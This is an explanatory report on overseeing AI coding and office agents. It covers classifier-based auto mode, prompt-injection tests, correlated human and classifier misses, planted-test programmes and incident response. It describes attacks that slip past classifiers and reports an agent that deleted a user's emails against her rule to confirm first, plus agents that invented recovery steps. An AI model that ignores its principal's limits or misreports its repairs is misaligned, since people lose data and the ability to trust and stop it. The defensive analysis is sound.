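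Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier more directly in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic the ones that got through. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of those attacks while making its changes, so the results on the unseen set better indicate how the classifier would handle new attacks. If the miss rate on the unseen set also began at 12%, it would have ended near 8%.

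Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test AI agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Successful attacks would have led to harms such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The zero is mostly due to the models themselves. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The OpenAI figures are better evidence of what a reviewer adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, so Auto-review and the sandbox around it prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's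 synthetic test, though the versions and attacks were different.

Repeated runs of one scenario are also not independent attacks, so the margin of error depends on the number of scenarios. None of the 72 scenarios succeeded, but up to about 4% of similar ones could still work against these models (the upper end of a 95% interval). Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model which isn't in the reported results. An attacker who tuned attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode running might do better. The comparison between companies is also provisional, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without either vendor's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

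### The misses that remain

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve commands all day, but objects that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about injection than about accidents. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a second package, which steals data, before running the tests. Fetching files and running tests are both normal, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch this. He asked for more independent confirmation, and said he would concentrate on keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

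Independent tests give his objection some support. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell them apart. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

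Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a reviewer that judges a command by its observed effects. Their system runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, lists the files it changed and the connections it attempted, and then decides whether to keep the result. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the reviewer blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. In a related test, a reviewer that had to predict the effects from the code prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the twins.

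The 62.7% is not an estimate of auto mode's miss rate in normal use, because the researchers ran Anthropic's software with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, and the harm in every dangerous task was hidden somewhere the classifier did not check. Their own method also has limits. An attacker could write a tool that does no harm until it runs outside the test environment, and a finance office can't make a bank transfer in an isolated copy to find out where the money goes.

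Automated reviewers can also fail when a request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests whose target or scope was unclear, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason is that 93 of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The tests date from April, before Anthropic made further changes, and the researchers chose requests that would be hard to judge.

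Anthropic's own review of misses points to the same weakness. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the instruction was in the user's own message. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but it could be dangerous if the user pasted in a stranger's email, because the classifier may treat the stranger's words as the user's.

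Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got hostile code to run under auto mode through a series of steps that each looked reasonable. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that this worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of a second attack worked in three of five and four of five. These samples are tiny, and the attack wasn't among Trajectory Labs' scenarios, so it doesn't contradict its finding of no successful attacks. It does show that a perfect score on one set of attacks is weak evidence of safety against others. Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs the agent noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. He first called the attack prompt injection, then corrected this because the agent never followed planted instructions.

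Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode can replace careful review, and it still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The company has shown that people do badly at permission prompts, but its testers were answering a stream of mostly routine requests. The recommended reviews cover a small number of actions that the reviewer already knows are important. Nobody has measured how much better people do under those conditions.

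### Three ways to share the decisions

The simplest arrangement lets the classifier decide alone, as auto mode does until it reaches its limit on blocked actions. The classifier can judge thousands of actions without tiring or taking up people's time, but nobody sees the harmful actions it allows.

Alternatively, the classifier can send some actions to a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's set of customer stories, describes a prototype at the self-driving company Nuro. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Nuro's engineer dropped the prototype when auto mode arrived. If the same share of actions went to the finance employee, they would get 200 prompts a month, ten times as many as a check for mismatched account numbers would produce.

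The value of human review depends heavily on which actions the classifier sends to a person. Suppose agents propose 100 hostile actions and 10,000 legitimate ones. The classifier rates 70 of the hostile actions as clearly bad, 20 as uncertain and ten as safe. It also rates ten legitimate actions as clearly bad and another 90 as uncertain. Suppose also that a person stops 60% of the hostile actions they see and 6% of the legitimate ones, roughly as Yan's participants did when asked about every action.

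| Arrangement | Hostile actions stopped | Legitimate actions stopped | Prompts for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks only what it is sure about | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Classifier blocks everything it suspects | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Classifier blocks what it is sure about and asks about the rest of its suspicions | 82 | About 15 | 110 |
| Classifier asks about everything it suspects | 54 | About 6 | 190 |

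Asking a person about everything suspicious stops the fewest attacks, because the person approves many actions that the classifier would have blocked. It does, however, interrupt legitimate work less often. A team that wants human judgement without losing detection should let the classifier block the clear cases and ask a person only about the doubtful ones. The numbers here are invented, and a person who sees so few hostile actions among the prompts might well stop fewer than 60% of them.

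None of these arrangements catches the ten hostile actions that the classifier labeled harmless. For those, a team needs triggers for human review that don't depend on the classifier's label. Vorwerck gives two examples. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. The finance office's check for mismatched account numbers would serve the same purpose.

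### Using a model to gather evidence

A model can also find the facts a person needs and leave the decision to them. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in this role with AgentMonBench, a benchmark of three sets of 100 software cases. For one set, the researchers deleted requirements from a specification, and the model had to identify which of the program's behaviours were no longer specified. For another, they changed five behaviours in each program without making its existing tests fail.

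The remaining set is the closest to reviewing an agent's work. It comes from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The model receives the session only up to the objection and must identify the decision the user should have checked, along with the evidence for it.

Given the raw record, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of these sessions. Sun and colleagues then used ordinary software to organise the record, so that each of the agent's actions appeared with the request behind it and the response that followed. This raised the rate for all eight models, to between 37% and 61%. For three of the models, the average rate with the raw record fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third, where a person would need the most help.

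Even the best models therefore cited none of the correct evidence in about four sessions out of ten. A reviewer who relied on such a summary might check the wrong thing, or conclude that nothing needed checking. A model could also find the evidence and still misunderstand it. The researchers added their method to Codex for five research tasks, and Codex then told the user about problems it had otherwise left out, such as test data that had leaked into training. These five cases illustrate the method but can't show how often it works.

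The benchmark scores models, so it doesn't show whether people make better decisions with the evidence. It also contains no injections. An attacker could plant text to keep the model from mentioning a suspicious step, or to supply a harmless reason for it. The model should therefore point the reviewer to the original records.

### Why the miss rates cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to estimate the safety of two reviewers by multiplying their miss rates. If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and a person who sees every action misses 40%, the two together would seem to miss 4%. The correct formula is:

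P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(person misses | classifier misses)

The last term is the person's miss rate on the attacks that got past the classifier. It equals the person's overall miss rate only if the person and the classifier miss attacks independently, but attacks that fool one will often fool the other.

Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are plausible. The classifier misses 2% of the crude ones and 82% of the plausible ones, or 10% overall. The person misses 35% and 85%, or 40% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of attack, together they miss 7.6% of all attacks, nearly twice the 4% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only plausible attacks gets about 70% of them past both reviewers.

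Anthropic's experiment shows this pattern in real data. The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other two cells follow from the totals:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. If testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't list the commands, so it isn't clear why some were hard for both to catch.

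The testers didn't know the classifier's verdict, but in a working system the reviewer often knows that an automated check has passed an action, and may look less closely as a result. If that knowledge raised the reviewer's miss rate from 40% to 70%, the pair in the earlier example would miss 7% of attacks even if their misses were otherwise independent. Yan's participants stopped slightly less overreach when a model had screened the actions first, though that difference could be due to chance. It is safer to show the reviewer the evidence without a badge saying the action has passed a check.

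Planted content can also mislead two layers at once. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent may also get past the classifier. Keeping tool results away from the classifier removes one shared cause of failure, because the attacker can't address the classifier directly, but it doesn't help when the resulting action looks ordinary. The payment to the thief's account would look ordinary to a classifier that sees only the request and the payment, and to an employee whose approval prompt gives little detail. Checking the payment against the supplier record would help much more than adding a third reviewer with the same information.

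## Testing the review process and responding to a caught attack

A finance office could review payments for a year without learning how many thefts it had approved. It knows which payments it stopped, but an approved theft looks like any other paid invoice until the supplier complains. To measure its detection rate, the office has to plant some bad payments and count how many the reviewer stops.

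### A test procedure

Anthropic's swapped command is a simple version of such a test, with one dangerous prompt per person in a staged study. A team can do the same thing in ordinary work:

1. List the anomalies the reviewer is supposed to catch. For the invoice assistant, these might be a changed account number, an inflated amount, a second payment of the same invoice and an unrequested edit to a supplier's record. For each one, write down what on the screen would give it away. If nothing would, fix the prompt before testing the employee.
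2. Make each planted action harmless whatever the reviewer decides. The software can display a payment to a false account and cancel it if the employee approves. If the employee chooses to hold the payment, the software should reveal the test before they phone the supplier about it.
3. Tell reviewers that tests happen, but not when. Vary the type of anomaly, and place the tests at random, including late in long sessions and on busy days.
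4. Plant some unusual but legitimate actions too, such as a change of bank that the supplier has already confirmed. Record every miss and every legitimate action the reviewer stops, with the reason, because an ordinary payment that the reviewer stops may have a real fault.
5. Report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately for each type of anomaly and each level of workload, such as the number of prompts already answered and the number per hour.

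An average detection rate can hide the effect of workload. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy. It dropped by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on.

Planted prompts test only the reviewer. To test the whole arrangement, the office can also send its own mailbox an altered invoice that names a second account belonging to the company. This test shows whether the agent tries to pay that account, whether any trigger fires, and whether the employee stops the payment. It also exposes bad payments that go through without a prompt.

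### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used planted tests for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a recorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that this gives screeners frequent feedback, which the job otherwise lacks because real threats are so rare.

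The largest published test of the method covers four years at one European airport, with about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compares screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

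Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests, while their average score on planted images rose to about 90% over the four years. Some planted images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on planted images should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. Likewise, an office should not expect its reviewers to catch real fake invoices as often as test ones, since its staff will probably invent less convincing invoices than a thief would.

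The rise in scores is also hard to interpret, because screeners may have improved or may have come to recognise the images. At least 10% of the images changed each year, which left many in use for a long time. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an earlier study, recommends a large collection that represents the items screeners need to find.

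The airport could not measure false alarms because its system only counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. An office can avoid this problem by recording why the employee stopped each payment.

Even a good testing programme is of little use if its results are incomplete. In 2016, GAO, the US government's audit office, told the Transportation Security Administration to make sure that airports submitted complete test results to its national database. Software problems had left the data incomplete and unreliable, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. A later audit recommended that the agency document how it used tests by headquarters staff to check the quality of airports' own tests. A company could similarly have someone outside the finance team run some of the tests.

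### How planted tests change the reviewer's job

Planting threats makes them less rare, so reviewers should miss a smaller share of them. If the finance office planted tests at the airport's rate of 2.9%, the employee would see about 58 planted payments a month along with the four real thefts. Bad payments would rise from 0.2% of the total to about 3%. The office would then be measuring detection by an employee who sees a bad payment almost every hour of review, and the employee might catch a smaller share if the tests stopped.

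The experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* suggest this effect can be useful. Students searched for a letter that was present in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 trials that always contained the letter, students found it more often in the ordinary trials, without raising more false alarms. In a later eye-tracking experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

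The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for two letters but only one ever appeared in the planted trials, they got no better at finding the other. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. Similarly, if every test in the finance office involves a changed account number, the employee may learn to compare account numbers and pay less attention to amounts.

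Feedback after each planted trial helped, particularly with the letter that the researchers planted less often. But most of the benefit seems to have come from the change in how common the students thought the targets were. The students were doing simple searches, and nobody appears to have tested whether planted actions have the same effect at permission prompts.

Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who have only seen threats in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image. Similarly, a payment prompt that reads "This was not a test" could lead an employee who has just spotted a real theft to assume the payment is safe. The prompt should instead state that the payment is real and still needs checking.

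### How many planted tests are enough

Suppose a team wants to show that its reviewer catches more than 90% of planted actions. If the reviewer's true detection rate is p, the chance of catching n in a row is pⁿ. The team needs a run long enough that a reviewer at 90% would complete it less than 5% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For p = 0.90 this gives 28.4, so 29 consecutive catches support a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence. For p = 0.95 it gives 58.4, so 59 consecutive catches support a rate above 95% with the same confidence.

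Even a reviewer who catches 95% of planted actions has only a 23% chance of passing this test, which requires catching 29 in a row. The team should therefore decide beforehand what happens after a miss. If it allows one miss, it needs 46 planted actions to support a catch rate above 90%, or 93 to support a rate above 95%. It should not restart the count after each failure until the reviewer passes, because a reviewer whose true rate is 90% has about a 5% chance of passing one attempt but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten.

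The formula also assumes that every test is equally hard and that one result doesn't affect the next. Catching 29 test attacks at the start of sessions is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch one at the fiftieth prompt, and catching 29 altered account numbers is no evidence that they would catch an altered amount. A team needs a separate run of tests for each point in the session and each type of alteration it wants to make a claim about.

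Few reviewers would come close to passing at the detection rates people have shown in experiments so far. It is more useful to estimate their detection rate and see whether a change to the review process improves it. Thirty tests give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%.

Comparing individual reviewers takes more tests. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of screeners' scores, meaning the share of the variation between them that reflects real differences instead of luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

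r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Doubling 100 tests to 200 would raise the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400.

An employee who reviews all 2,000 payments could answer 100 planted prompts in less than two months at the airport's rate. For an employee who sees only the 20 payments with mismatched accounts, even 29 tests would take more than a year at two a month. The office could pool results from several employees, but that would measure the group rather than any one person. It could also give the employee 29 cases in one afternoon, which would show whether they can recognise a bad payment when they expect one, but not whether they do so during an ordinary week.

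### Why cheaper measures are weak substitutes

Approval rates, decision times and confidence ratings are easier to collect than results from planted tests, but they don't measure whether the reviewer stopped the actions that should have been stopped. When bad payments are rare, careful and careless reviewers have nearly the same approval rates. A recorded approval is also weak evidence of scrutiny, since people had explicitly approved most of the overreach that went ahead in Yan's standing-rules group.

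Decision time is slightly more useful, because a very short time can rule out careful reading. If a prompt takes ten seconds to read and the reviewer answers in one, they didn't read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that they did, because the reviewer may have been interrupted or may have studied the wrong part of the screen. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who used the chronological log took longer than those who used the ledger but approved more malicious actions. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can wait before they click.

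Managers also can't use reviewers' confidence to judge how much they miss, since the programmers who missed silent defects were usually sure of their solutions. Asking reviewers how sure they are may still help them decide when to get a second opinion.

### Whether training lasts

People who noticed an attack in HAT-Lab said they would be more cautious afterwards, but the researchers didn't test them again. Nobody seems to have followed reviewers of AI agents for months after training. The closest evidence comes from anti-phishing training, including exercises in which an organisation sends its own staff fake phishing emails.

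In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) trained employees of a German public agency to recognise phishing emails. After four months, employees were still better at telling phishing from legitimate emails than before the training, but after six months they were not. Short reminders restored the improvement, and those using videos or interactive examples worked best.

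Results from ordinary work are less encouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month study that sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a US hospital system. Employees who received training after falling for an email later fell for others only about 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

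The studies used different training and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. The German employees knew they were judging emails, while the hospital staff were doing their jobs. Training may teach people what an attack looks like without making them look for one when they are busy. A finance office should therefore repeat its training at least twice a year and judge it by the results of planted tests, not by how many people finish the course.

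### An agent that would not stop

A reviewer who spots something wrong also needs a way to stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an open-source agent called OpenClaw manage her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Her screenshot shows the agent continuing to issue delete commands as she asked it what it was doing.

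Yue later told the agent that it had stopped only after she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). The agent, which had made the error on its own and not because of an injection, admitted breaking her rule and promised not to do it again. She lost hundreds of emails, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

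The arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports, and Yue had come to trust it with small tasks. That success said little about whether her instruction would hold in her real inbox. Yan cites the case to argue that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced limit. Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 38 involved an agent that ignored an instruction. In another 28 cases, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context when software condensed a long session. (Some reports may appear in both counts.)

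A request to stop can fail in the same way if it reaches the agent only as another message. The stop control must work outside the model, by ending the process or cutting off the agent's tools, and the reviewer must be able to reach it from wherever they approve actions. A company can test this by starting a harmless task and timing how long the reviewer takes to end it from a phone.

### Why denying one action is not enough

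After a reviewer denies an action, the agent usually keeps running with the planted text still in its context. A hijacked agent may then try to reach the same result another way. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping three in a row is about 22%.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. This would help when an agent has made a mistake. But a hijacked agent is already following someone else's instructions, so it might not obey the user's new restriction.

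Shutting the agent down completely every time a reviewer rejects an action would be excessive. Most of the 20 invoices with mismatched accounts come from suppliers that really have changed banks, so the employee can hold the payment and call the supplier. The response should begin once the supplier denies changing banks, or as soon as the agent proposes something plainly outside the task after reading untrusted content.

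| Step | What the finance office would do |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent | End the process from outside the conversation and cancel any scheduled runs |
| Revoke its credentials | Withdraw its access to the bank, the mailbox and the accounts system |
| Preserve the record | Save the original email, the session log, the permission prompts and the supplier record's history |
| Discard the contaminated context | Close the session, remove any notes or memories it saved, and move the email out of the agent's reach |
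| Check earlier actions | Review everything the agent did after it first read the email, including actions that needed no approval |
| Undo what can be undone | Ask the bank to recall payments, restore altered records and warn the supplier by phone |

Ending the agent's process doesn't protect a password it has already sent to the attacker, and revoking the password doesn't stop a program that is deleting local files, so both steps are needed. Revoking access is much easier if the agent has its own credentials. If it shares them with the payroll system, the employee handling the attack may hesitate to revoke them because that would also interrupt payroll.

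The office needs to save the log before it closes the session, because some products keep little of what the agent did. It should copy the log without opening it in another agent, which could follow the planted text. The replacement session also shouldn't start from the old session's summary, since the attacker's claim about the new bank may be stated there as fact.

The agent may have done harm before the first action that looks wrong. Among the file-damage reports that recorded whether users noticed the harm, about 10% of users noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. The office should also check other sessions that read the same email, and look for changes to supplier records that could redirect next month's payments.

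Some harm will be permanent. In 40% of the file-damage reports where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover the data. Recovery took substantial work, such as restoring a backup, in another 29% and was easy in the remaining 31%. A leaked password can't be made secret again, so the office has to replace it. The hijacked agent should not do the repairs, partly because agents in some of these reports invented recovery steps.

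A team should find out before an attack which of the agent's actions it can undo. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only two clearly showed a means of recovery. The systems may have recovery features that their documents don't describe, so a buyer should ask the vendor and then rehearse the steps. The paper also points out that an operator can have a complete record while the people affected know nothing about it. The team should tell the packaging supplier that someone has access to its email, because the attacker may also be writing to its other customers.

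### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The assigned overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article sets no minimum detection rate.

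High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary invoice assistant would probably fall outside the rule. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
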